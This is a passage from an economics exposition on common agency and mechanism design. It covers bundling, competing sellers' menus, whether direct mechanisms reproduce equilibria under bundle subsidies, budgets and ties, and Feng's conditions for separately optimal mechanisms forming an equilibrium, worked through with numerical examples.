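$$\sum_j\frac{p_j\,v_j}{\bar p_j\,(\bar v_j-v_j)}\le 1,$$

where $\bar v_j$ and $v_j$ are the highest and second-highest valuations of good $j$, and $\bar p_j$ and $p_j$ are their probabilities. For example, if two goods are each worth 1 or $a$ with equal probability, $a$ must be at most 1/3. With three such goods it must be at most 1/4. If there are two goods and $a$ is 0.5, a seller with one buyer can earn at most 1 by selling separately, but a bundle at 1.5 sells three-quarters of the time and earns 1.125.

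Ties explain why the condition is so strict when there are several buyers. Suppose two buyers tie for the bicycle at a valuation below the highest possible one. Separate auctions would ignore the buyers' reported valuations of the piano, but a seller of both goods can use those reports to decide who gets the bicycle. Mikami shows that this makes some lies less attractive, which lets the seller either charge high-value buyers more or sell goods that would otherwise go unsold. If each good sells only at its highest possible valuation, buyers have no gains for the seller to recover in this way.

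Even with opposed valuations, one seller may do best with separate prices if it can sign a contract before the buyer knows exactly what she wants. In an example from Gao's *Dynamic Decoupling in Multidimensional Screening* (2025), a traveller values a flight to Athens at $v+\varepsilon$ and one to Barcelona at $v-\varepsilon$. She knows $v$, which is uniform on $[0,\tfrac12]$, when she signs the contract, but learns $\varepsilon$, which is uniform on $[-\tfrac12,\tfrac12]$, only later. The two flights together are always worth $2v$ to her, and the best price for the pair is 1/2, which earns the seller 1/4.

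The seller can instead charge $2v^2$ in advance for the right to buy either flight later at $\tfrac12-v$. A traveller with a high $v$ pays more now for lower prices later, as with a shop's premium membership. This earns the seller 1/3 and raises the traveller's average gain from 1/8 to 1/6, because she no longer takes flights she hardly wants. Gao proves that combining advance fees with separate prices is optimal under certain conditions, including that the traveller's initial information does not affect how her later valuations depend on one another.

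A seller may also know how each valuation is distributed but not how the two are related. Carroll assumes that such a seller judges each menu by the lowest expected revenue it could bring in, and proves that separate selling is then optimal. For example, the bundle at a price of 1 earned 1 when valuations were opposed. But valuations of each good can still be uniform on $[0,1]$ if the two add up to 0.9 for 90% of buyers and both exceed 0.9 for the other 10%. The bundle then sells only to that 10% and earns 0.1. Separate prices of 1/2 earn 1/2 in both cases.

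## How the result fails when the tax depends on the whole bundle

In the proof of Proposition 1, the consumer can settle her dealings with each firm separately. She cannot do this if her tax depends on everything she buys. In an appendix to the April version, Gao and Luo give an example with two firms with no costs. Every consumer values each firm's good at 1. The regulator pays a consumer 1 if she buys exactly one good, and nothing if she buys neither or both.

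| She buys | Value of the goods | Subsidy | Payoff at prices $p_1$ and $p_2$ | Payoff if both goods are free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good 1 only | 1 | 1 | $2-p_1$ | 2 |
| Good 2 only | 1 | 1 | $2-p_2$ | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 0 | $2-p_1-p_2$ | 2 |

Suppose both firms give their goods away and she takes only good 1. This is optimal for her, since no combination of goods and subsidy is worth more than 2 to her. Neither firm earns anything, but neither can do better. If firm 1 charges 0.1, she gets 1.9 by buying good 1, with or without good 2, and 2 by taking good 2 alone, so she switches. She likewise refuses any other offer that would cost her money, including a lottery, because she can get 2 from the rival for free.

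In the direct version, each firm gives her only what she took before. Firm 1 gives her good 1 for free, and firm 2 gives her nothing. Firm 1 can now raise its price. Gao and Luo have it charge just under 1, but any price below 2 works, because buying the good also earns her the subsidy. At a price of 1.9, for example, she gains 0.1 by buying and nothing by refusing. So although the direct mechanisms are incentive compatible, they are not an equilibrium.

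The proof breaks down because it needs the buyer to gain by changing her message to firm 1 alone. Suppose firm 1 charges 1 in the original game and she keeps buying only good 1, for a payoff of 1. If she drops good 1, she gets 0, and if she adds good 2, she still gets 1. She gets 2 only by dropping good 1 and buying good 2 together.

The ties in the last column allow a truthful equilibrium. If each firm's direct mechanism gives its good away and the consumer takes both, nobody can gain by deviating. The firms and the consumer get the same payoffs as before, but she now has two goods and no subsidy, so the original outcome isn't reproduced. A tax of 0.5 on buying both goods would eliminate this truthful equilibrium. The consumer would then take only one good when both are free, and the original equilibrium would survive. But with truthful direct mechanisms, only one firm would sell. If it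 charged a positive price, the other firm would undercut it, and if it charged nothing, it would raise its price. No truthful equilibrium would therefore exist unless the firms randomised.

### Price competition created by a subsidy

The consumer values each good independently of the other, but the subsidy makes them perfect substitutes. The first good she buys is worth 2 to her, including the subsidy of 1. A second good is worth 1 but makes her lose the subsidy, so it adds nothing. The two firms therefore compete as if they sold identical goods to a buyer who wants only one.

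This is Bertrand competition, in which each firm undercuts the other until the price reaches cost. Although nobody accepts firm 2's offer, it keeps firm 1's price at zero. If the regulator paid the buyer only 0.5 for buying good 2 alone, good 2 would be worth 1.5 to her, and firm 1 could charge 0.5.

More elaborate offers do not help the firms when they choose their offers at the same time. Babaioff, Grofman and colleagues (2026), in *On Competing Sellers with Substitutable Goods*, study two sellers who may offer any menu of lotteries to a buyer who wants only one good. She visits the sellers one after the other, in whichever order she likes. In every equilibrium where neither seller randomises over menus, the seller of the better good earns the difference in value between the goods and the other earns nothing, as with posted prices.

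Commitment changes this when sellers can offer lotteries. *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design for Competing Sellers* (2025) finds that sellers of identical goods who post prices face Bertrand competition even if one moves first, but that they can earn money if they may also offer lotteries. Babaioff and colleagues calculate that if each good is worth 2 and the buyer must visit the first mover first, the first mover earns $2/e\approx0.74$. Her best menu contains infinitely many lotteries, although the buyer's values are known and the buyer takes only one lottery. The unused lotteries deter the second seller from cutting his price, because the buyer would then switch to a cheaper lottery from the first seller, and the second seller would gain too few extra sales to make the cut worthwhile.

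### Subsidising each good separately

Now suppose the regulator pays the consumer $s$ for each good she buys, whatever else she buys. Her payoff is

$$(1+s-p_1)\,q_1+(1+s-p_2)\,q_2,$$

where each quantity is 0 or 1. She buys good 1 whenever it costs no more than $1+s$, so firm 1 charges $1+s$ whether firm 2 gives its good away, charges 5 or offers nothing. Deleting an unused offer from firm 2's menu changes nothing. With $s=0.5$, each firm charges 1.5. The regulator spends 1 per consumer, all of which goes to the firms, and the consumer gains nothing.

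A regulator who wants to help consumers might therefore prefer the bundle subsidy. Suppose the subsidy is 0.4 for buying exactly one good. One good is then worth 1.4 to her and both are worth 2, so a second good adds 0.6. Each firm charges 0.6 instead of the 1 it would charge without a subsidy. If firm 1 charged 0.7, she would gain 0.7 by buying its good, with or without the other, and 0.8 by buying only the other. In equilibrium she buys both goods and gains 0.8, and the regulator never pays the subsidy.

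Direct mechanisms reproduce this equilibrium, since she accepts both firms' offers. In this family of examples, they fail only when the subsidy is at least 1. A second good then adds nothing, and one firm's offer goes unused. A non-separable tax can therefore break the result, but does not always do so.

### Restoring the equilibrium with menus

When the subsidy is 1, menus restore the original equilibrium, as the menu theorem implies. Firm 2 lets the consumer choose between "nothing" and "good 2 for free". She chooses "nothing", but would take good 2 instead if firm 1 charged for its good. Firm 1 doesn't need an unused offer, because the free good she already takes from it is enough to deter firm 2.

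Pavan and Calzolari's extended reports also work. Firm 2 asks the buyer whether she is buying good 1 and gives her good 2 for free only if she says no. She has no reason to lie, because good 2 is worth 2 to her if she doesn't have good 1 and nothing if she does. If firm 1 raises its price, she refuses good 1, tells firm 2 so and gets good 2.

### Why Gao and Luo exclude taxes on bundles

Gao and Luo say that restricting taxes to separable ones simplifies the government's set of policies. They present the example as evidence that the revelation principle fails without this restriction, and they expect that analyzing more complex taxes would require new tools.

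The August revision adds a practical reason for basing a tax only on the quantity bought. Governments charge excise taxes on tobacco, alcohol and motor fuel per unit sold and collect them through the seller. A tax on bundles would be harder to collect this way, because the government would have to match each person's purchases from different sellers.

### Substitutes and complements

Taxes are not the only link between firms. The examples from here on are constructed for illustration, except where a source is named.

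Tastes can have the same effect as the subsidy. If a consumer wants either a bicycle or a scooter but not both, and each is worth 2 to her, her payoffs are those in the first table. If she buys the bicycle, the scooter firm's unsold offer again keeps the bicycle's price at zero.

When each firm sells a single unit, a simple sum measures the link. Let $V(q_1,q_2)$ be the value of a bundle to the consumer, including any tax or subsidy, and let

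$$L=V(1,1)-V(1,0)-V(0,1)+V(0,0).$$

$L$ is zero if her payoff is additively separable, negative for substitutes and positive for complements. In Gao and Luo's example it is $-2$. Since $V$ includes taxes, a tax on bundles can also remove a link. If owning both a bicycle and a piano gives her an extra 0.2, a tax of 0.2 on buying both makes her two decisions independent.

Complements do not by themselves make unused offers necessary. Suppose the firms know the consumer's valuations and care only about revenue, and she can refuse either firm. Let $S$ be her equilibrium payoff. Each firm raises its price until she would do equally well without it, so she must be able to get $S$ from either firm's menu alone. If the goods are complements, making both choices together would give her at least $2S$. But $S$ is the most she can get, so $S$ must be zero, and she can get that by refusing both firms,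 without any unused offers.

The equilibrium survives when we delete firm 2's unused offers. The consumer still gets nothing without firm 1, and she has fewer of firm 2's offers to combine with firm 1's good, so no new offer by firm 1 can earn more than it would have before.

Private information changes this. Suppose half of consumers are keen and half are casual, and the firms cannot tell them apart.

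| | Either good alone | Both goods |
|---|---|---|
| Keen consumer | 1 | 3.1 |
| Casual consumer | 0 | 2 |

Each firm sells its good for 1 and also offers a lottery that gives a 50% chance of the good for 0.3. Every consumer buys both goods outright, so nobody takes a lottery and each firm earns 1 per consumer.

If firm 1 raises its price, it loses the casual consumers, who gain nothing even at a price of 1. A keen consumer can refuse good 1 and gain 0.2 from firm 2's lottery, so she pays at most 1.9 for good 1. Selling just to keen consumers at that price earns firm 1 only 0.95 per consumer. Firm 1 also gains nothing by selling casual consumers a lottery of its own and charging keen ones more for the whole good.

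Direct mechanisms omit the lotteries. Without them, a keen consumer who refuses good 1 gains nothing, because good 2 alone is worth exactly its price. Firm 1 can charge her almost 2.1 and earn nearly 1.05 per consumer, so it is no longer an equilibrium for both firms to charge 1. Both firms care only about their own revenue, and there is no tax.

### A spending limit

A limited budget links otherwise unrelated goods. As *RARE* (2026) notes in a study of pricing games, money spent on one good is no longer available for others. In *Budgetary Effects on Pricing Equilibrium in Online Markets* (2015), the buyer chooses the bundle with the highest value net of prices among those she can afford. Suppose she values a bicycle and a piano at 1 each and has 1 to spend. At prices of 0.5 each, she buys both. If the bicycle's price rises to 0.6, she can afford only one of them and buys the piano. If the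 piano cost 0.3 and the bicycle 0.6, she would still buy both.

Direct mechanisms can reproduce that equilibrium because both firms sell in it, but they cannot reproduce the equilibrium in the following example. A consumer has a voucher for 1 that she can spend on piano lessons from one firm and tennis lessons from another. Any unspent part is worthless to her. One lesson of either kind is worth 2 to her, and two of the same kind are worth 3. Each firm can give at most two lessons, and offers one for 0.5 or two for 1. She takes one lesson from each firm, which gives her 4.

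If the piano firm drops its single lesson and sells only the pair for 1, she can take two tennis lessons instead. Either pair is worth 3 to her, and she plans to choose tennis in that case. A discount on the piano pair doesn't change her choice, because she has no use for the leftover money unless the price falls to 0.5, when she could also afford a tennis lesson. If the piano firm raises the price of a single lesson, she again prefers the two tennis lessons.

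Nobody buys the two-lesson offers in equilibrium, so direct mechanisms omit them. The piano firm can then raise its revenue from 0.5 to 1 by selling two lessons for the whole voucher, because the only alternative is a single tennis lesson.

### Prices that depend on purchases from a rival

Firms can link the consumer's purchases themselves if they can see what she buys elsewhere. Suppose she values each good at 1 and there is no tax. Each firm charges her 1 for its good if she also buys from its rival, and nothing if she doesn't.

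The consumer gets 1 by taking either good alone and 0 by taking both, so suppose she takes only good 1. If firm 1 starts charging for it, she takes good 2 for free instead. If firm 2 offers its good unconditionally at a positive price, she still does best by taking only good 1. So neither firm can earn anything. But in the direct version firm 2 offers nothing, so firm 1 can charge almost 1. The firms' exclusive discounts have the same effect as the regulator's subsidy, even though the consumer's tastes are additively separable.

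Szentes (2015), in *Contractible contracts in common agency problems*, goes further and lets principals write contracts that depend on their rivals' contracts, such as a promise to match a competitor's price. Under Gao and Luo's bundle subsidy, each firm could charge 2 and promise to match any lower price. If firm 2 then cut its price to 1.9, firm 1's price would fall automatically, and the consumer could keep buying from firm 1. Firm 2 would gain nothing from the cut, so firm 1 could keep charging 2 instead of 0.

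### All-or-nothing participation

Under intrinsic common agency, a consumer must accept both firms' offers or neither. If she values each firm's good at 1, she accepts when the two prices add up to 2 or less. Firm 1 can therefore charge at most 2 minus firm 2's price, even though the consumer's payoff is additively separable. Prices of 0.5 and 1.5 form an equilibrium, and so do two prices of 1.

This link changes the prices, but it does not make unused offers necessary if payoffs are otherwise separable and the firms have no costs and care only about revenue. A consumer who accepts both contracts takes her favourite item from firm 2's menu, whatever firm 1 offers. Deleting the items that no participating consumer takes leaves these choices unchanged and can only make participation less attractive to consumers who were staying out. A new offer by firm 1 therefore attracts no more buyers, and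 earns no more, than it would have before the deletion.

Unused offers can matter under the same rule when firms care about each other's sales. Martimort and Stole (2003), in *Contractual Externalities and Common Agency Equilibria*, study two retailers who buy from one manufacturer, whose marginal cost rises with its total output. If the retailers sell in separate markets, each can offer a single quantity and payment, and the equilibrium output is the same as with full price schedules. If they sell in the same market, unused offers can support any output from the Cournot level, where each retailer takes the other's quantity as fixed, up to the competitive level, where the retail price equals marginal cost.

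For example, suppose a total output of $Q$ sells at a price of $2-Q$ and costs $Q^3/3$ to make. With single offers, total output is about 0.85. With price schedules, it can be anything from 0.85 to 1. If one retailer orders less to try to raise the retail price, the manufacturer sells more to the other retailer, using offers it would otherwise leave unused.

If the manufacturer may also accept just one contract, price schedules still support the same range of outputs. But with single offers, the manufacturer doesn't supply both retailers in any pure-strategy equilibrium, because one retailer would gain by ordering more and becoming its only customer.

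Martimort and Stole also find that the range shrinks when the manufacturer must deal with both retailers and the retailers do not know its costs. A manufacturer with slightly different costs would choose some of the offers that previously went unused, so the retailers must consider what they would pay under those offers and can no longer set them only to deter each other.

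## April 2026: when separately optimal mechanisms form an equilibrium

Gao and Luo start from an equilibrium in arbitrary mechanisms and turn it into one in direct mechanisms. An economist who is still looking for an equilibrium has none to start from, but she can fix the rivals' menus and find each principal's best direct mechanism by standard methods. If every principal's mechanism is optimal given the others, whether they together form an equilibrium depends on how the agent breaks ties. Feng studied this question in a paper dated 28 April 2026, six days after the first version of Gao and Luo's.

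For the main results, Feng assumes that each principal cares only about her own outcome and the agent's type. Gao and Luo's firms fit this assumption, since each cares only about its own revenue.

### The agent's indirect utility

To find a firm's best reply, Martimort and Stole used the consumer's indirect utility, the most she can get from an offer once she has bought optimally from the rival. Feng extends this to any number of principals and any kind of outcome. If $T_{-i}$ stands for the menus of all principals other than $i$, the agent's indirect utility from an outcome $x_i$ is

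$$v_i(x_i,\theta\mid T_{-i})=\max_{x_{-i}\in T_{-i}}u(x_i,x_{-i},\theta).$$

For example, suppose a consumer values a bicycle at 0.7 and a piano at 0.4, and gets an extra 0.2 from owning both. The piano costs 0.5. Without a bicycle, she buys nothing and gets 0. With a bicycle, she also buys the piano and gets $0.7+0.4+0.2-0.5=0.8$ before paying for the bicycle. The bicycle firm can therefore treat her as someone who values a bicycle at 0.8 and never buys pianos. If the piano's price rises to 0.7, she no longer buys it, and the bicycle is worth 0.7 to her.

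Principal $i$ now has an ordinary problem with one principal. If $V_i$ is her payoff, she chooses the direct mechanism $\gamma_i$ that maximises $\mathbb{E}[V_i(\gamma_i(\theta),\theta)]$ subject to

$$v_i(\gamma_i(\theta),\theta\mid T_{-i})\ge v_i(\gamma_i(\theta'),\theta\mid T_{-i})\qquad\text{for all }\theta,\theta'.$$

Feng's Lemma 1 says that the solution also gives her best menu, which consists of every outcome that $\gamma_i$ assigns to some type. No other menu earns her more, provided that the agent breaks ties on this menu in her favour. The proof is short:

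1. Take any other menu. The agent's choices from it assign an outcome to each type.
2. Each type's choice is the best for her on that menu, once she has chosen optimally from the rivals' menus. The assignment is therefore an incentive-compatible direct mechanism.
3. Since $\gamma_i$ is the best such mechanism, the other menu earns principal $i$ no more than $\gamma_i$ does.

Step 3 holds no matter how the agent breaks ties on the other menu. A deviating principal therefore cannot gain from the agent's indifference, and ties matter only when all the principals offer their optimal menus.

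The indirect utility has a kink at any type where the agent changes what she takes from a rival. Feng shows that the slope can only rise at such a kink, so the envelope formula still holds and economists can use it to solve each principal's problem.

### Two optimal mechanisms that conflict

The next example follows the payoffs in one of Feng's examples, but the story is invented. Two public agencies can each send a repair crew to a tenant's home or stay away, and the tenant cannot refuse a crew. A type 1 tenant needs exactly one crew, and a type 2 tenant needs none. An agency earns 5 by sending a crew to type 1, 10 by staying away from type 2, and nothing otherwise. Each cell lists the payoffs of agency 1, agency 2 and the tenant.

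| | Type 1, agency 2 sends a crew | Type 1, agency 2 stays away | Type 2, agency 2 sends a crew | Type 2, agency 2 stays away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agency 1 sends a crew** | 5, 5, 0 | 5, 0, 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 10, 0 |
| **Agency 1 stays away** | 0, 5, 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 10, 0, 0 | 10, 10, 10 |

At type 1, the tenant's payoff from two crews or none could be any number below 10 without affecting the argument.

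Suppose agency 2 lets the tenant choose whether it sends a crew. Type 1 then has an indirect utility of 10 whatever agency 1 does, because she can tell agency 2 to stay away if agency 1 sends a crew and ask agency 2 for one if it doesn't. She therefore has no reason to lie to agency 1. Type 2 strictly prefers that agency 1 stay away. Agency 1 can therefore ask for the tenant's type, send a crew to type 1 and stay away from type 2. This mechanism is optimal because it gives agency 1 the most it can earn from each type. The same mechanism is optimal for agency 2.

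However, the two mechanisms cannot both work as planned. If type 1 reports truthfully to both agencies, two crews arrive and she gets 0. She does better by telling one agency that she is type 2. Each agency assumed in its calculation that she would lie to the other.

Feng's condition for avoiding this conflict is called utility-preserving recombination. For each type, at least one of the agent's best combinations from the menus must give every principal $i$ the payoff $V_i(\gamma_i(\theta),\theta)$ she expected. If such a combination exists, the agent's plan can select it, and by Lemma 1 no principal gains by offering something else. The mechanisms' menus then form a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. The tenant's case fails this condition because both of type 1's best combinations give one agency 0 instead of the 5 it expected.

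### Why the menus fail when type 1 is common

Let $p$ be the probability of type 1. Suppose both agencies offer a choice and type 1 asks agency 1 for the crew with probability $r$. Then agency 1 earns $5pr+10(1-p)$, and agency 2 earns $5p(1-r)+10(1-p)$.

An agency could instead send a crew to everyone. Type 1 would then tell the other agency to stay away, so the deviating agency would earn 5 from type 1 and nothing from type 2. For neither agency to gain by this, we need

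$$5pr+10(1-p)\ge 5p\qquad\text{and}\qquad 5p(1-r)+10(1-p)\ge 5p.$$

Adding the two inequalities removes $r$ and gives

$$5p+20(1-p)\ge 10p,$$

which holds only if $p\le 4/5$. If $p$ is 0.9, for example, the agencies earn 6.5 between them, but each could get 4.5 by sending a crew to everyone. However the tenant divides her requests, at least one agency earns less than 4.5 and deviates.

At $p=4/5$, the menus form an equilibrium only if type 1 tosses a fair coin. When $p$ is lower, they form an equilibrium for more values of $r$. If $p=1/2$ and she tosses the coin, each agency earns 6.25, which is less than the 7.5 it expected but more than the 2.5 it would get by sending a crew to everyone. Utility-preserving recombination is therefore sufficient for an equilibrium but not necessary.

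The game still has an equilibrium when $p$ is above 4/5, but with smaller menus. Suppose both agencies send a crew to everyone, which earns each of them $5p$. An agency that stayed away from everyone would earn $10(1-p)$. An agency that offered a choice would earn no more than that, because type 1 tenants already have a crew from the other agency and would tell it to stay away. Neither agency deviates if $p$ is at least 2/3. Type 1 tenants get two crews and a payoff of 0.

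The agencies offer a choice only because they earn something from type 2. In another of Feng's examples, the agent must accept both principals or neither, and the principals earn nothing from type 2. Each principal can then drop the second option without losing anything, and the two menus are not an equilibrium if type 1 has positive probability.

### Conditions that prevent the conflict

Feng gives three conditions, each of which guarantees utility-preserving recombination on its own:

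- No type is indifferent between two different combinations from the menus.
- The agent's preferences are weakly separable, so what she gets from one principal never changes how she ranks another's outcomes.
- At most one principal offers more than one outcome.

The first condition works because incentive compatibility makes each principal's planned outcome part of some best combination for the agent. If each type has only one best combination, all the planned outcomes must belong to it.

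When only one principal offers a choice, the agent can break ties in that principal's favour without affecting anyone else. Feng finds equilibria of this kind in which one firm sells a single basic product and the other sells a range of upgrades, as when a phone network offers one plan and a manufacturer offers several handsets.

To see why separability works, suppose the agent's payoff is a sum of terms $u_i(x_i,\theta)$. Her indirect utility is then

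$$v_i(x_i,\theta\mid T_{-i})=u_i(x_i,\theta)+\sum_{j\ne i}\max_{x_j\in T_j}u_j(x_j,\theta).$$

The sum on the right does not depend on $x_i$. Incentive compatibility therefore means that $\gamma_i(\theta)$ maximises $u_i$ on principal $i$'s own menu. Because this holds for every principal, the planned outcomes together maximise the agent's total payoff, so it is optimal for her to tell all the principals the truth.

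If she is still indifferent between two bicycle offers and between two piano offers, all four combinations are equally good for her, so she can break each tie in favour of the firm that made the offers. The tenant cannot do this, because a crew from either agency alone is among her best combinations, but a crew from each is not.

For weakly separable preferences, Feng starts from one of the agent's best combinations and replaces its items with the planned outcomes one at a time. If replacing an item from principal $i$ made the agent worse off, then by weak separability she would strictly prefer the old item to $\gamma_i(\theta)$ whatever the other principals gave her. She would then have a reason to lie to principal $i$, so $\gamma_i$ would not be incentive compatible.

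This result complements Gao and Luo's theorem. When taxes are set good by good, each firm can find its best mechanism without knowing anything about the other firms' offers, and an economist need not check separately that these mechanisms form an equilibrium.

In a related result for markets with several agents, Han shows that his robust equilibria are also strongly robust if agents' payoffs are additively separable and no principal cares about her rivals' actions. He also believes that, with one agent, separability is enough for a revelation principle for robust equilibria, without the 2008 theorem's requirement that the agent never be indifferent.

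### Harmless ties without separability

Utility-preserving recombination can also hold when none of the three conditions does. Suppose a consumer values a bicycle with a lock at $\theta$, which is uniform between 1 and 2, and either item alone at half as much. A second bicycle or lock is worth nothing to her. Two firms with no costs each offer a bicycle or a lock for 2/3. She must buy from both firms or from neither, so she buys a bicycle from one and a lock from the other if $\theta$ is at least 4/3. She doesn't care which firm supplies which item, and neither do the firms, because each earns 2/3 either way.

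The prices are also optimal. If firm 1 charges a price $p$ near 2/3 for each item, the share of consumers who buy is $2-(p+\tfrac23)=\tfrac43-p$. Firm 1 earns $p(\tfrac43-p)$, which is highest at $p=2/3$. Feng finds a class of such equilibria, in which firms offer bundles that complete each other and charge the same price for all of them.

In Feng's other application, each of two principals controls one part of a policy, and the agent wants the parts to add up to her type. If types lie between 0 and 1, principal 1 might want to supply 0 to types below 1/2 and 1/2 to all others, while principal 2 wants to supply the rest. Both get what they want if principal 1 offers 0 and 1/2 and principal 2 offers everything from 0 to 1/2. An agent of type 1/2 could also take 0 from principal 1 and 1/2 from principal 2, but the planned choice of 1/2 from principal 1 and 0 from principal 2 is just as good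 for her.

The tenant's problem has the same structure, since she also wants a particular total number of crews. But the agencies would like to send a type 1 tenant two crews in total, and she wants only one.

### Equilibria that the method misses

A principal who offers only the outcomes of her direct mechanism has no unused offers on her menu. Feng's Proposition 2 shows that, if the agent is never indifferent and the principals do not randomise, the method finds an equilibrium if and only if each item on each menu is chosen by at least one type.

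One direction follows from the construction, because every item on the menus is the planned outcome of some type and the agent has no ties. For the other direction, take an equilibrium without unused offers and let each principal's direct mechanism give every type what that type already chooses. The menus do not change, so the principals have the same deviations available. If some other direct mechanism earned a principal more, she could have gained by offering its outcomes as a menu in the original equilibrium.

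Unused offers can matter even though no principal cares about her rivals' outcomes. In the following example, adapted from one of Feng's, the two types are equally likely. Principal 1 can give $a$, $b$ or $c$, and principal 2 can give $A$ or $C$. Each cell lists the payoffs of principal 1, principal 2 and the agent.

| | Type 1, $A$ | Type 1, $C$ | Type 2, $A$ | Type 2, $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
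| **$a$** | 4, 4, 5 | 4, 1, 3 | 1, 0, 5 | 1, 3, 7 |
| **$b$** | 0, 4, 1 | 0, 1, 6 | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 3, 1 |
| **$c$** | 3, 4, 4 | 3, 1, 2 | 4, 0, 6 | 4, 3, 3 |

Suppose principal 1 offers all three of her outcomes and principal 2 offers only $A$. Type 1 takes $a$ and type 2 takes $c$, so the principals earn 4 and 2 on average. Principal 2 would earn 3.5 if type 1 took $A$ and type 2 took $C$. But if principal 2 offers both, type 1 takes $C$ with $b$, which gives type 1 a payoff of 6 instead of 5. Both types then take $C$, and principal 2 still earns 2. Offering only $C$ also earns her 2, so she has no reason to change her menu.

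No type takes $b$ in equilibrium. If principal 1 removed it, type 1 would prefer $A$, and principal 2 could offer both outcomes and earn 3.5. Type 2 would then take $a$ with $C$, and principal 1's average payoff would fall from 4 to 2.5.

In the only equilibrium without unused offers or random menus, principal 1 offers $c$ and principal 2 offers $C$. The principals earn 3.5 and 2, so the unused offer makes principal 1 better off without hurting principal 2. It also raises the agent's average payoff from 2.5 to 5.5.

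Feng proves that this kind of improvement over the best equilibria the method finds is impossible in two cases. The first is when the agent has a single type. This is unsurprising in a model where the agent cannot refuse, because each principal can impose their own favourite outcome. The second is when there are two principals and one of them wants the same outcome for every type.

### Principals who care about their rivals' outcomes

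A principal can learn from the indirect utility how much the agent can get from the rivals' menus, but not which items she takes. A principal who cares about those items, like the bicycle firm that saved money when the piano went out on Monday, must therefore know the agent's whole plan, including how she breaks ties after a deviation.

Feng extends the method to these principals when the agent's plan is consistent, meaning that removing options she was not choosing does not change her choice. Every optimal plan is consistent if she is never indifferent. When she is indifferent, she can choose inconsistently and still optimally, as type B does in Pavan and Calzolari's example when she punishes principal 1 for removing an option she was not taking.

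For an agent who randomises, Feng uses a stronger rule, Luce's choice axiom. Suppose the agent chooses three equally good combinations with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If the first becomes unavailable, she must choose each of the others with probability 1/2. Feng stresses that rational choice does not imply either rule.

Even when the agent's plan is consistent, the method can miss equilibria that rely on unused offers. In the prisoner's dilemma, the indifferent agent chooses cooperation from both principals unless one of them removes it. As long as principal 2 offers both actions, principal 1 earns 2 by offering only cooperation and 1 by offering only defection, so cooperation is principal 1's best direct mechanism. The same is true for principal 2. But if principal 2 offers only cooperation, principal 1 can defect and earn 3.

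Feng shows that the best direct mechanism generally recovers only part of each equilibrium menu, and only while the rivals keep their full menus. Extended direct mechanisms can recover a full menu if the menu has no more items than there are possible combinations of the rivals' outcomes.

### Assuming the favourite equilibrium

Lemma 1 lets each principal assume that the agent breaks ties in her favour. Whitmeyer's theorem of November 2026 shows that a single principal must be similarly optimistic for the ordinary revelation principle to hold in every environment. She must value each mechanism by the equilibrium that is best for her.

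In his two-agent example, the direct mechanism has equilibria that give the principal payoffs of 3 and 1, and adding a message leaves only the equilibrium that gives her 3. If she values a mechanism at the average of its best and worst equilibrium payoffs, she values the direct mechanism at 2 and the mechanism with the extra message at 3.

No other direct mechanism closes this gap. The principal earns 3 for certain only if the outcome always matches both agents' types. Each agent has two types and two possible reports, so his two types must send different reports. The four pairs of types use up all four pairs of reports, leaving none for the outcomes that discourage lying. A direct mechanism whose best equilibrium gives the principal nearly 3 also has an equilibrium that gives the principal about 1. Whitmeyer proves the general theorem by extending this construction to any finite set of equilibrium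 payoffs.

A principal who is unsure how likely the types are must also be optimistic about their probabilities. Suppose she chooses outcome 0 or 1 and earns 4 if it matches agent 2's type, and nothing otherwise. Agent 2 is type 0 with a probability of either 75% or 25%, and the agents know which, but the principal does not. Agent 2 always prefers outcome 0, so his report is no help. Agent 1 wants the same outcome as the principal, but he has only one type, so he has nothing to report in a direct mechanism. His knowledge of the probabilities, like a shopper's knowledge of rival prices, is not part of his type. If the principal lets agent 1 choose the outcome, she earns 3 on average in either case. A direct mechanism that always chooses 0 earns her 3 in one case and 1 in the other, so it is as good only if she assumes the favourable case. Whitmeyer shows that this extra optimism is unnecessary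 if agents also report the probabilities.

*What it is to Obey* (Whitmeyer, 2026) proves a similar result for the obedience principle, under which a designer can simply recommend an action to each player. When players have private information, the principle holds in every game only if the designer assumes they will play the equilibrium she prefers.

These theorems concern one principal, whose assumption that the agent will break ties in its favour cannot conflict with anyone else's. Two principals may need the same agent to do different things. In the tenant's case, agency 1 would most like type 1 to ask it for the crew, and agency 2 would most like her to ask agency 2. Both responses are optimal for her, but she can follow only one. When the agent's payoff is separable and principals care only about their own outcomes, both principals' assumptions can be correct, because how the agent breaks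 a tie between one principal's offers doesn't affect the other principal.

Principals who agree on their favourite outcome may still be unable to reach it. In an example from *Common Agency with Non-Delegation or Imperfect Commitment* (2023), only the agent knows whether the state is 1 or 4, and each of two principals chooses a number from 1 to 4. Each principal earns 8 if both numbers match the state. Otherwise, each earns 1 if the sum of the numbers is even and −1 if it is odd. The agent earns 1 if principal 1 chooses 1 and principal 2 chooses 4, and 0 otherwise.

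A single principal who controlled both numbers could ask for the state and earn 8, because the agent would get 0 whatever she reported. With two principals, the numbers can always match the state only if both menus include 1 and 4. But the agent then takes 1 from principal 1 and 4 from principal 2 in both states, and each principal earns −1.
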